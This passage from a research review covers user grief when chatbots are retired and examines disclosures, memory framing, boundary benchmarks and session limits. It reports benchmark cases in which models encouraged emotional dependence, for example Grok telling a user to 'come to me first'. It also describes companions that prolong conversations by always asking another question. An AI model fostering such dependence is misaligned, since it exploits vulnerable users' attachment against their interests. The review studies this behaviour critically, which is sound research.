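Lai argues that the protest grew because OpenAI had taken away users' choice of model. Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% made demands about rights or consent, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Grief and attachment were about equally common in both groups. Thirty-one posts are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that offering a choice of models might reduce the protest without doing much to ease the grief.

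Wu followed the campaign for much longer, collecting 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and sorting them with another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini. Some people wanted to keep GPT-4o because they valued the way of interacting they had built up over long use, while others thought the replacements inadequate or OpenAI's decisions unreasonable. Users also complained about changes to GPT-4o before OpenAI retired it.

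When OpenAI announced the retirement, it said that only 0.1% of its users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. The figure also doesn't count people on the free version who would have liked to use GPT-4o but could not select it.

OpenAI could have kept running the old model, at a cost, but it probably couldn't have trained a new one with the same character. An OpenAI developer explained that random factors in each training run alter a model's personality, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*.

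### Had the newer models lost their empathy?

Many protesters said that GPT-5 was cold. A clinical comparison published in 2026, *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by giving GPT-4o and two newer OpenAI models the same emotionally difficult scenarios and scoring their replies against clinical criteria. The models did not differ significantly in empathy. The newest was better at recognising a crisis, but its advice was less safe.

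The change users noticed may still have been real. The newest model in the comparison was GPT-5-mini, which is smaller than the main GPT-5 model. Two equally empathetic replies can also sound like different people. A widower who is used to short, wry messages may dislike a longer, more careful reply that a clinician would score just as highly. Expectations matter as well, since Shi and colleagues found that people who had wanted a chatbot saw more empathy in equally empathetic replies. Someone who has just lost a favourite model probably has the opposite bias.

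### What people try to save

How users respond to a closure depends partly on what they think they are losing. Lai, drawing on Banks's study, notes that some Soulmate users thought of their companion as an idea or a set of data that they could move to another service. Others thought it was inseparable from the app, so for them it died when the app closed. Few people in the #Keep4o posts talked about moving to another company's chatbot. Lai takes this as a sign that these users saw the companion as part of OpenAI's system, but people who had already moved had little reason to post under a hashtag demanding GPT-4o's return.

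Doubao's 11 days of notice let researchers compare posts from before and after the shutdown. Ling and Zou (2026), in *After the lights go out*, gathered 5,372 posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and followed the 114 accounts that posted in both periods. Before the shutdown, 43% of these accounts' posts asked ByteDance to keep the service or objected to its decision. About 20% mentioned saving records, 13% mentioned moving a character elsewhere and 4% mentioned rebuilding one. Fewer than 2% discussed using another AI service simply as a substitute.

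Accounts that posted more about companionship, shared history or farewell before the shutdown also posted more about saving records and rebuilding the character afterwards. For every additional 10 percentage points of this language, the odds that a later post was about rebuilding were about 50% higher, even after Ling and Zou adjusted for how often the account had already raised the subject. The odds that a later post was about saving records were about 15% higher.

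These figures describe talk rather than completed actions, and the sample includes reposts and a few media accounts. The researchers also searched for words about saving and moving characters, so they were more likely to find such posts. Even so, if a company offered departing users a discount on some other chatbot, most of these people probably would not want it.

Rebuilding doesn't always work. Another user Sixth Tone interviewed, Chen, had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with a Doubao character based on her former boyfriend. When the shutdown came, she moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for a copy on a third platform, but neither felt the same. She also said that chatting had become an addiction and made her cling to the past instead of moving on. She might have suffered when she lost the character even if she was better off without it.

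### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested whether giving up AI for a while leaves people better off. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses for AI services and checked for messages sent from participants' ChatGPT accounts on other devices.

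The one-day group served as the control. Its members also had a short break, so they had less reason to guess that the researchers expected them to fare worse. Everyone answered surveys before, during and at the end of the two weeks, as well as short daily questions about who they had seen.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group. If loneliness follows a bell curve, this would move a person in the middle from being less lonely than 50% of people to being less lonely than about 54%. The effect is small and very uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to one nearly twice as large. Zhao and colleagues had planned a sample large enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.3, three times the one they found.

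People in the 14-day group also met more people face to face and felt better supported. The gap between the groups in time spent socialising grew over the fortnight. They did not work longer or shorter hours. When asked how their social lives had changed, 42% described an improvement, about the same share noticed little or no change, and 9% described a mixed or worse experience. Some had asked a relative for a recipe or discussed an idea with a colleague when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Nearly 8% of the answers explicitly mentioned turning to people instead of ChatGPT.

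Those exchanges suggest how a practical tool could make someone lonelier without acting as a companion. A neighbour may not be the best source of advice on descaling a kettle, but may go on to ask how the person is. The effect was larger among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, but it did not depend on how many minutes a day they used it.

Two weeks after the break ended, the 14-day group was still less lonely than the control group, by 0.16 standard deviations. Only 442 people answered this follow-up, about seven in ten of those who began. The 14-day group said they were using AI less than the control group, but the usage records that some of them shared did not show a significant difference. It is therefore unclear why the effect lasted.

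Unequal dropout also weakens the trial. By the end of the two weeks, 26% of the control group had left, compared with 14% of the others. The control group stood to earn a bonus of $5.71, and the others $80. Zhao and colleagues adjusted statistically for the dropout and got similar estimates. Participants also knew which group they were in, and those who had managed to go without AI may have been inclined to notice the benefits.

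### Why a break can help when a shutdown hurts

The trial may seem to contradict the stories of grief, but the two kinds of study looked at different people in different situations.

Most participants in the trial did not use ChatGPT as a companion. For 84%, the most frequent use was work and other productive tasks, and only 3% of the conversation topics the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. A fifth had never used AI socially. Someone who uses ChatGPT to tidy up spreadsheets loses some convenience in a fortnight without it, which is a much smaller loss than that of Li, who had talked to her companion for hours every day.

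The researchers also accepted only people who were willing to go without AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many of those who would have missed it most. The bereaved man might well have refused, because he would have had nobody to write to when he lay awake at night.

Participants had agreed to stop, and they knew when they could start again and that their accounts and saved chats would still be there. Soulmate users had no such assurance, and Replika users spent weeks not knowing whether the companion they remembered would return. This difference could matter a great deal, even to someone strongly attached. People can miss a partner who is away for two weeks without mourning as they would after a death or divorce.

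The studies also measured different things. Zhao and colleagues found an average effect on loneliness and none on emotional state or general wellbeing, but averages could hide a few people who had a miserable fortnight. The forum studies recorded people when they were most upset. Neither method would detect someone who grieves for a month, then starts seeing friends more often and is less lonely by the summer.

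So the trial gives some reason to think that ordinary users would benefit from using less AI, but not that a company can switch off a companion without hurting the people attached to it. To learn whether a break would help those people, researchers would have to recruit heavy companion users, let them decide when to stop and check on them often enough to intervene. Cutting down gradually might suit such users better than stopping abruptly for a fortnight, but the trial did not test this.

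### How common is severe distress?

Forum posts show that some people become severely distressed when a chatbot changes. They also record what people say they have lost, in their own words and at the time, which a survey a year later could not do. Comparisons with other periods suggest that the reaction goes beyond the forum's usual complaints. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) also describes users reporting grief comparable to that of losing a person.

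We can't tell from these studies what share of users feel this way, because their percentages are shares of posts. Those percentages also depend heavily on which posts the researchers count. Boles reports that among posts expressing attachment-related loss, about 20% on the Replika forums and 15% on the ChatGPT forums also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". In the working paper, which covered all posts after the Replika update, 0.65% (63 posts) contained mental health terms. The two analyses used different sets of posts and may have used different word lists, but most of the gap probably comes from dividing by all posts rather than only those expressing loss.

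Neither figure is a good guide to Replika's users as a whole. According to the working paper, the app had 2.5 million active users. The posts it analysed came from 3,784 people, equal to about 0.15% of that number. If each of the 63 posts came from a different person in real distress, that would be about one user in 40,000. The true figure could be far higher, because the other 99.85% did not post, and some people in despair tell nobody. Also, not every post that mentions depression comes from someone who is depressed. When the researchers read 100 posts related to serious mental health effects, only 34 explicitly described a mental health struggle.

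The #Keep4o figures have the same problem. Lai's 1,482 posts came from just 381 accounts, almost four posts each, so one very upset person could be counted several times. People who post publicly may also exaggerate, especially when they are trying to change a company's mind. De Freitas told Boles that Reddit users are probably heavier users than most and may have fewer friends offline. He expects them to react more strongly than the average person, though he suspects the design of the apps also contributes.

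Surveys of the public come closer to giving a rate, but they have asked about milder feelings. In the Elon University survey, 24% of companion users expected to miss AI a lot, which is much less serious than being unable to cope. Nobody has yet published a survey that questioned a random sample of a product's users before a major change and again afterwards. The company planning the change is best placed to run one, since it knows the date in advance and can reach users who never post. It could also see who stopped logging in, but it would have to ask them whether they left because they were heartbroken or because they no longer needed the app.

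## Does telling users what the chatbot is keep their attachment in check?

Users who are less attached to a chatbot would have less to mourn when a company retires it. Telling people plainly what they are talking to might be an easy way to limit their attachment. There are four kinds of such statements, and each gives users different information.

The most familiar disclosure is a notice that the chatbot is an AI, shown once or at intervals. A statement of role and limits explains what the chatbot is for and what it cannot do. In *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists*, psychologists who helped plan a chatbot for people awaiting eating disorder treatment wanted it to make clear from the start that it was not a crisis service. A fiction label marks a character's words as invented. A memory statement tells the user whether the chatbot will have any record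 of the current session next time.

The bereaved man already knows that he is talking to an AI, so a notice saying so would add nothing. A statement of the app's limits might be more informative, because he may assume that it would quickly notice if he were in danger. Experts interviewed for *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that Wysa, a mental health chatbot, and Replika eventually recognised a crisis, but took too long and needed the user to state the risk explicitly. The researchers argue that companies should at least tell users about this weakness.

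No experiment seems to have tested whether fiction labels reduce attachment to a companion. Character.AI has long displayed a notice that everything its characters say is made up. According to The New York Times, that notice appeared above the chats of a 14-year-old boy who became attached to one of its characters and died by suicide in 2024. His case shows that a strong attachment can form despite a label, though one case can't show how most users respond.

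### Most users already know

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 1,500 people discussed policy issues with a chatbot. Some first saw a label saying it was an AI, some saw a disclosure that it intended to persuade them, and some saw neither. Afterwards, 98% of those who saw neither said they had talked to a chatbot, compared with 99% in the other two groups. Nearly 30% of those who saw neither also wrongly remembered seeing an AI label. Disclosing the intent to persuade did make the chatbot less persuasive, perhaps because it told people something they did not already know. However, the experiment was about political opinions, not attachment.

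An AI label has more effect on people who would otherwise believe that a person is writing to them. Kleinert and colleagues' participants felt less close to their partner when they knew it was an AI. A 2024 study cited by Shi and Fang found that AI-written replies could help people feel heard, but less so when labeled as AI. Replika users never thought they had a human partner, so these results are little guide to how a label would affect them.

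### Could reminders make lonely users feel worse?

Some laws now require companion chatbots to remind users repeatedly that they are talking to a chatbot, and New York requires a reminder at least every three hours. No published trial appears to have tested how this affects attachment by randomly assigning companion users to receive repeated reminders or none.

In February 2026, two researchers warned in an opinion article that reminding users a chatbot isn't human might fail or do harm. Linnea Laestadius studies public health at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo studies media and technology at Michigan State University. According to UW-Milwaukee's summary, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know their companions aren't human and become strongly attached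 anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person who might judge them or gossip, and confiding brings people closer. A reminder could therefore strengthen the bond it is meant to weaken.

The two researchers also worry that reminders could cause distress. Some users are comforted by a companion but sad that it is artificial, a conflict researchers have called a "bittersweet paradox". One woman in Nguyen and colleagues' study had been telling her chatbot that she might lose her boyfriend. She wrote that talking to an AI made her sad because it felt as if "I don't have anyone else to turn to". A pop-up saying that her companion was not human would have told her what she already knew, at a bad moment. In the most extreme case the two researchers describe, a reminder that the companion is out of reach in this world might encourage suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join it.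 They note that a young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message.

Two parts of this argument are in tension. If users already know that a chatbot isn't human, a reminder should not make them more willing to confide in it. It could do so only by bringing the fact to mind at a particular moment, and then it might also make some people feel less attached. The evidence that people confide more in something non-human comes from comparing chatbots with people, not chatbots with and without reminders. The concern that reminders could upset people is more convincing because it doesn't depend on whether reminders make people confide more, although nobody knows how often they cause distress.

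*Tool or Companion?* takes the opposite view, though not in direct reply. It argues that treating chatbots as social entities is misleading and may endanger vulnerable people, and that presenting them differently could prevent harm. The two positions are compatible if presenting chatbots differently means changing their personality and displays of warmth, rather than adding a notice to a chatbot that still behaves like a partner.

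Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research into when to send reminders and when to hold them back, since a reminder may do less harm in a casual conversation than in one about loneliness. Campos-Castillo told Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, that the aim should be to protect vulnerable users without taking away the benefits some people get. Reminders on a timer arrive whatever the conversation is about. If the man starts writing at eleven and is still writing at two, a three-hourly reminder might arrive in the middle of the hospital story.

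### Knowing it is a program and grieving anyway

In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and presumably knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges with ELIZA she asked him to leave the room.

She had no false belief for a notice to correct. Experiments from the 1990s onwards suggest that people apply social rules to computers without deciding to, for example by being polite to them. Kaffee and colleagues explain attachment to chatbots using this work and the theory of parasocial relationships, which the sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl proposed in 1956 to describe the one-sided bonds that audiences form with broadcasters. A chatbot strengthens such a bond because, unlike a newsreader,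 it answers. A reply that seems understanding can feel like understanding even to someone who knows it comes from a chatbot, just as two equal lines in a well-known optical illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them.

Grief also depends on what a person has lost. If the man's assistant changed, he would lose the one place where he talks about Ruth at night, the habit of going there, and a way of writing that it brought out in him. These losses would be real even though the assistant is only a program. In earlier research on Replika, Laestadius and her colleagues described the chatbot as "too human and not human enough". *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises their finding that users felt intense loss when the company abruptly changed or ended the relationship.

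Some users' attachment does depend on what they believe the chatbot is. In an experiment on chatbot memory, one participant called the chatbot a good listener but did not feel especially close to it, because "its feelings and empathy are not real". Others found it easier to talk because something without feelings could not judge them or find them a burden. A notice that the chatbot has no feelings could therefore make some users less attached and others more attached.

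### A companion that remembers or a stranger that forgets

Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) reported that experiment in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*. They recruited 127 US adults for two chats about a day apart, each typically lasting around three minutes. For 64 of them, the chatbot introduced itself as a "friendly companion" that would remember what they shared, and the second session showed the first conversation above the new one. For the other 63, it introduced itself as a "friendly stranger" that would remember nothing.

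Everyone answered emotional questions about subjects such as loneliness and broken relationships in one session, and factual questions about subjects such as books and cooking in the other. The order of the sessions was random. The questions were the same for both framings, and GPT-4o wrote short acknowledgements of the answers.

Overall, the framing made no significant difference to how honest people said they had been, how comfortable they felt, how much they enjoyed the chat, whether they wanted to continue or how much they wrote. Cox and colleagues did find differences when they looked at the order of the topics.

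| Order of topics | Rating, from 1 to 7 | Stranger | Companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional first | Comfort in the emotional session | 5.92 | 5.20 |
| Factual first | Comfort in the emotional session | 6.04 | 5.87 (not significant) |
| Factual first | Enjoyment of the emotional session | 4.77 | 5.70 |
| Factual first | Wish to continue after the factual session | 4.43 | 5.48 |
| Factual first | Wish to continue after the emotional session | 4.27 | 5.24 |

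People who had to discuss loneliness straight away were more comfortable with the stranger than with the companion. One person wrote, "It wouldn't remember anything so I YOLO'd and shared personal info". Some people who talked to the companion found the same questions intrusive. After a first chat about books and music, the gap in comfort closed, and people enjoyed the companion more.

The bereaved man began with letters to the bank, which is closer to the factual-first order. If the result holds for him, telling him the chatbot will remember would make him keener to carry on, and telling him it will forget would make him less keen. But participants gave these ratings after very short chats, and Cox and colleagues did not measure dependence. They also had no group without a framing, so either framing could have caused the difference. With six outcomes and several comparisons for each, one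 or two of the significant results may be due to chance.

The stranger framing has a drawback for someone in distress. It may help him start on the worst part of his story, but a trauma therapist would return to the subject later, and a chatbot with no record of the session can't do that the next night. A company must also be careful about what it means by "forget". Cox and colleagues kept both groups' messages for technical checks, though they did not read them.

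*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which concerns teenagers' overreliance on companions, recommends giving users clear ways to delete the chatbot's memories or reset continuity, because remembered details can deepen a bond. This is an untested design proposal. In the four-week trial, access to earlier chats had little effect on attachment.

### What companies tell their models to do

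A notice is a line or two in a conversation that may run to thousands of words, and the rest of the conversation can weaken its effect. In the same trial by Kirk and colleagues, the chatbot's warm manner shifted people's view of it from "tool" towards "friend", even though they knew it was an AI. Companies therefore also try to influence what their models write.

Anthropic addresses users' reliance on its general-purpose models partly through *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document it uses to train them. The document says that Claude should not encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest, and that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

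Askell and colleagues are wary of a fixed rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional. They fear that training a model to follow such a rule even where it does not help the person could teach it to prioritise protecting itself over meeting people's needs. Their approach leaves more room for a reply that suits the user, but it is harder to check. The man might endorse his reliance late at night and regret it the next morning, and the model can judge only from his messages. The document also acknowledges that training is imperfect and that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. It does not fully cover some models Anthropic builds for specialised uses.

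OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. In late 2025 OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties". *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* quotes Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who says that under this section models should avoid patterns that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The section is "root-level", the Model Spec's highest rank, so neither users nor companies building on OpenAI's models are supposed to be able to override it. OpenAI later added principles for users aged 13 to 17 (OpenAI, *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025).

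OpenAI has also added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its new models, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. The company built the first tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. They are more useful for comparing OpenAI models than for estimating how often users get a bad reply.

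### Do the models keep boundaries?

Outside researchers have built their own tests. One is INTIMA, the benchmark in which replies encouraging companionship were more common than replies maintaining boundaries. Kaffee and colleagues started with 53 detailed Reddit posts about AI companionship and identified behaviours such as naming the chatbot, declaring love and preferring it to people. They had language models write prompts expressing each behaviour, and another model, Qwen-3, rated the replies.

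All four of the mid-2025 models tested explained their limitations when a user said the chatbot was "growing" or "learning". They were less consistent about emotional dependence. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a romantic partner or as human, but when users disclosed loneliness, grief or mental health problems, it and Google's Gemma-3 set the fewest boundaries. OpenAI's o3-mini more often pointed such users towards professional help or other people.

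Kaffee and colleagues find it worrying that boundaries weakened as users became more vulnerable. Whether it is worrying depends partly on what the benchmark counts as encouraging companionship, which can include asking a follow-up question or validating a feeling without redirecting the user. A widower who writes that the house is too quiet may need both, and he might feel brushed off if the chatbot answered that one sentence with a helpline number.

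A single message also can't show what happens over a longer conversation. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to play four invented users, including Ray, a recently widowed 58-year-old retiree. Each user began with an ordinary request or small talk. In some conversations, the user then treated the chatbot as more and more human, grew attached to it, came to depend on it, or did all three, and kept going even when the chatbot pushed back. In the control conversations, the user did none of these things. The researchers ran 800 conversations of up to 12 exchanges with eight models that were free to use in April 2026.

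A second copy of Claude Sonnet 4 scored every reply from 0 (maintains a boundary) through 1 (neutral) to 3 (actively encourages the bond). These are the averages across all conditions:

| Model | Accepts human-like treatment | Returns affection | Encourages dependence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
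| GPT-5-nano | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Grok Fast (older) | 0.83 | 1.14 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The averages are below 1 partly because they include the control conversations and the early exchanges. When users escalated in all three ways, Gemini 3 Flash and both Grok models averaged above 1.5 by the twelfth exchange, while both Claude models stayed below 0.5. Gemini 3 Flash told Ray that "you are never 'gone' from my perspective". When a user was handing over decisions, Grok 4.1 Fast told them to "come to me first".

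Claude models got the lowest, and therefore best, scores in a test where a Claude model played the user and did the scoring, so the test may have been biased toward them. Singh and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 score the same replies, and the models ranked in almost the same order. The worst model's score was about seven times the best model's when Claude did the scoring, but only 2.4 times when GPT-5.2 did, partly because GPT-5.2 hardly ever gave a 0. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the scores. Models from the same company scored similarly whatever their size, so Singh and colleagues think that the companies' training choices matter more than size. If they are right, a company with a high-scoring model could probably lower its score by training it differently.

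Earlier disclosures can also affect a reply. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) kept the latest message equally personal and varied how much the simulated user had disclosed before it. The models' replies differed, particularly in whether they accepted or challenged the user's view, and most of the differences could still be detected several messages after the user returned to lighter subjects. On several measures, the models differed most consistently from human supporters when people drew back from a painful subject, rather than when they opened up. If the man stops talking about the hospital and asks about a pension form, the chatbot's reply may still reflect what he said about the hospital.

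These three studies mostly tested general models without a companion company's instructions, so they can't show how Replika or a Character.AI character would behave. *CompanionBench* (2026) comes closer by including models made for role-play. It distinguishes real support from a display of warmth, in Chinese and English. The role-play models ranked near the bottom, even though they were the most immersive. None of these benchmarks measured whether real users became less attached to the models that kept better boundaries.

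### Limits people set for themselves

Some people decide for themselves what a chatbot is for. In *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK with mental health conditions who had used language models for support. Participants found the models useful for everyday worries, intrusive thoughts and loneliness, and valued being able to set the pace and look at a problem differently. They thought the models inadequate for crises, trauma and complicated situations involving other people.

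These limits resemble a statement of role and limits, but the users worked them out themselves, largely by comparing the chatbot with therapy they had already had. Many also took steps to protect their privacy. Purohit and Heuer regard this as a skill, but question whether people who are unwell should be responsible for safety, rather than companies and regulators.

The interviews record the limits people describe, but not whether they keep to them on a bad night. The twenty volunteers could explain their rules to a researcher, so they may be more careful than most users. The bereaved man has never had therapy to compare with his chatbot. Unless the app or someone he knows warned him, he could only learn by trying that it is a poor place to relive his memories of the hospital.

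## Do session limits and breaks help?

A time limit applies even if the user never learns what a chatbot is bad at. The usual argument for one is that signs of emotional dependence are correlated with heavy use, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. Loneliness may explain part of that correlation. Heavy use can mean long sessions, frequent sessions or months of either, and a company has to choose which to limit.

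### Four things a company can limit

| What the limit covers | How it could reduce dependence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per session | The user stops before the chat takes up the whole evening, which leaves time for sleep or other people | It cuts off someone in the middle of a painful story, who then opens another app |
| Sessions per day | The user gets through some bad moments without the chatbot and may turn to a friend | The user has one very long session instead, or has none left when a crisis comes |
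| Memory carried over | The user and the chatbot build up less shared history | The user has to repeat painful facts, and the chatbot can't tell that things are getting worse |
| Length of the whole programme | The user knows from the start that the support will end and can prepare to manage without it | The end date arrives while the user still needs help, or the user simply signs up again |

Many companions write in a way that prolongs conversations, which works against a time limit. Chen and Hiniker's participants said their companions ended each turn with another question. One man told his companion he felt a bit down, talked about it and felt better, which would have been a natural place to stop. But the companion asked him to describe the better feeling and added, "I've got all the time for you". A company could probably shorten such sessions without a timer by training its model to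 leave out the final question.

Short sessions don't prevent attachment. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people chatted for only five to ten minutes each weekday, and their sadness at parting still grew. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people turn to a chatbot, and how their use changes over time, may indicate dependence better than session length. By that measure, ten short chats a day would be more worrying than one long one. This study relied on self-reports, and participants' own sense of being dependent did not match their scores on existing questionnaires.

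The case for limiting memory is weaker. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) argues that a system that remembers a user's history deepens emotional dependence, but memory had little effect on attachment in the four-week trial. OpenAI already lets parents switch off memory and chat history on a teenager's linked account.

### A single session after a breakup

The strongest evidence for a short programme comes from a trial of a single chatbot session. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* describes the trial, which was preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their main hypothesis and planned analysis in advance. They recruited 254 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom who had been through a breakup, and randomly assigned 121 to one session with a chatbot called *overit* and 133 to a control group that only answered surveys.

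The session had four phases and typically lasted about 20 minutes, with a limit of 18 turns. The chatbot first asked what had happened and looked for beliefs such as "I'm not good enough". It then questioned the evidence for one of those beliefs. Next, it asked the user to consider other explanations. Finally, it asked what now felt different and ended with a definite farewell.

The researchers called Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice for every turn. One call wrote the reply, using only the instructions for the current phase. The other checked the last three exchanges against a list of milestones, such as whether the user had expressed a new insight. The researchers split the work because a model told to both comfort and challenge people tends to just comfort them.

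Both groups started with an average of about 36 points on a 16-question scale of breakup distress.

| Time after the session | Average fall, chatbot group | Average fall, control group | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 9.2 points | 3.7 points | 0.70 |
| About a month | 9.8 points | 7.3 points | 0.26 |

If improvement follows a bell curve, the average person in the chatbot group had improved more than about 76% of the control group after a week, and more than about 60% after a month. The chatbot group did not relapse; the gap narrowed because the control group caught up. The researchers suggest that the session may have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway, which would still help someone who is miserable now.

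The one-month result is less reliable. The researchers had not preregistered it, and they sent the one-month survey only to people who had finished the first day's questions. By day seven, a third of the participants had already dropped out, at similar rates in both groups.

The trial's control group had no conversation, so the benefit could have come from the questioning of beliefs or simply from 20 minutes of attention. People in the chatbot group also saw their distress converted into a "recovery score", which may have affected their later answers. Participants had separated almost 18 months earlier on average, so most were past the first shock. The effect also may not last. The researchers cite a study of 12 digital single-session programmes for depression. Nearly all brought immediate improvement, but only two still showed an effect after four weeks.

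Everyone who used *overit* had the same 18-turn cap, so the trial can't show whether the cap itself helped. To test that, the researchers would have needed another group who could keep talking or come back the next night. The trial does show that a chatbot can help within a tight limit, which counts against the idea that it must be endlessly available to be useful.

### OpenAI's break reminders

In August 2025 OpenAI began showing reminders during long ChatGPT sessions. The pop-up shown in OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reads "is this a good time for a break?" and has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The company did not say how long a session had to last before the reminder appeared, or whether it had tested the effect. In late 2024 Character.AI had announced a reminder that would appear after an hour of chat, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI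 won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. Some laws now require such reminders.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent than about whether people left having done what they came for. It also looked at whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. Return visits are a reasonable sign of usefulness when someone needs help with spreadsheets, but when someone wants comfort, daily visits could also be a sign of dependence. If a break reminder made visits shorter but no less frequent, neither measure would show a problem.

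OpenAI has since gone further for teenagers. It first made their reminders more frequent, and in August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens. The reminder now appears after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). A teenager who closes one chat and opens another should therefore still see it. Teenagers and their parents can also set "Quiet Hours", when ChatGPT is unavailable. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*, the reminders stress that ChatGPT is an AI and that nobody has to answer it immediately. That could relieve a teenager who feels rude leaving a message unanswered.

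A user can dismiss a break reminder with one tap and keep chatting, so it is unlikely to hurt anyone badly and may not change much. Quiet Hours stop the chat, including for a teenager in distress at two in the morning.

### Evidence from other media

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned chatbot users to a time cap or a break prompt. The 28-day ChatGPT trial that Shi and colleagues drew on required a minimum amount of use each day but set no maximum. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), which followed companion users over time, recommends break prompts and slowing down intense exchanges, but only as design ideas. The closest trial, by Zhao and colleagues, tested two weeks of abstinence from AI, mostly in people who used ChatGPT for work.

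Research on other media gives indirect evidence. The nearest equivalent to a chatbot's break reminder is probably a pop-up on an online slot machine. In 2015 Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths reported that players who saw a message saying they had played 1,000 games in a row stopped there in fewer than 1% of sessions. When the message also included advice and a comparison with other players, they stopped in about 1.4%. People who have played 1,000 games without a pause are unusually hard to interrupt, so a chatbot reminder could work better, but the result gives little reason to expect much from a pop-up alone.

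Real caps have done more. In an experiment published in 2018, the psychologist Melissa Hunt and her colleagues randomly assigned 143 students at the University of Pennsylvania either to spend at most ten minutes a day on each of Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat or to carry on as usual. After three weeks, loneliness and depression had fallen more among the students with the cap. Anxiety fell in both groups, perhaps because all the students were keeping track of their use.

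People will also accept limits they set themselves. In an experiment published in 2022, the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone users and gave some of them an app that let them choose daily limits for the following day. The limits were optional, but access to the app cut the use of social media and other tempting apps by about 16% over 12 weeks.

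Limits imposed on a whole population have a poorer record. In 2019 China restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. David Zendle and colleagues analysed about seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common afterwards. Their data covered players of all ages and did not identify minors, so they might have missed a fall in heavy gaming among children.

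These findings may not carry over to emotional support. Someone who stops halfway through describing a death may be left feeling worse, whereas leaving a feed of holiday photographs means missing very little. Students who spent less time on Instagram may also have felt better because they compared themselves with other people less, and chatting with a companion involves little such comparison. But any cap frees up time. In about 9% of the answers about how their social lives had changed, participants in Zhao and colleagues' trial credited more free time or fewer distractions from devices.

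That trial also shows how easily people can get round a limit. Despite the blocked sites and the bonus, 19% of those who finished the two-week break used AI during it. A company that caps its own app can't block competitors' apps, and it pays no bonus.

Interruptions can also annoy the people they are meant to help. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026) describes chatbots for people with cognitive impairments that limit conversations, interrupt long ones and steer users towards other people. Carers and professionals valued these features because they feared that AI would displace already fragile relationships. Users did not always welcome them, especially when the chatbot was easier to reach than a person. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers designing small obstacles for ordinary chatbots dropped the idea of a long lockout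 because it seemed out of proportion to a short exchange and might feel like a punishment. However, they wanted to make people think harder about a chatbot's answers rather than use it less.

### From two hours a day to none

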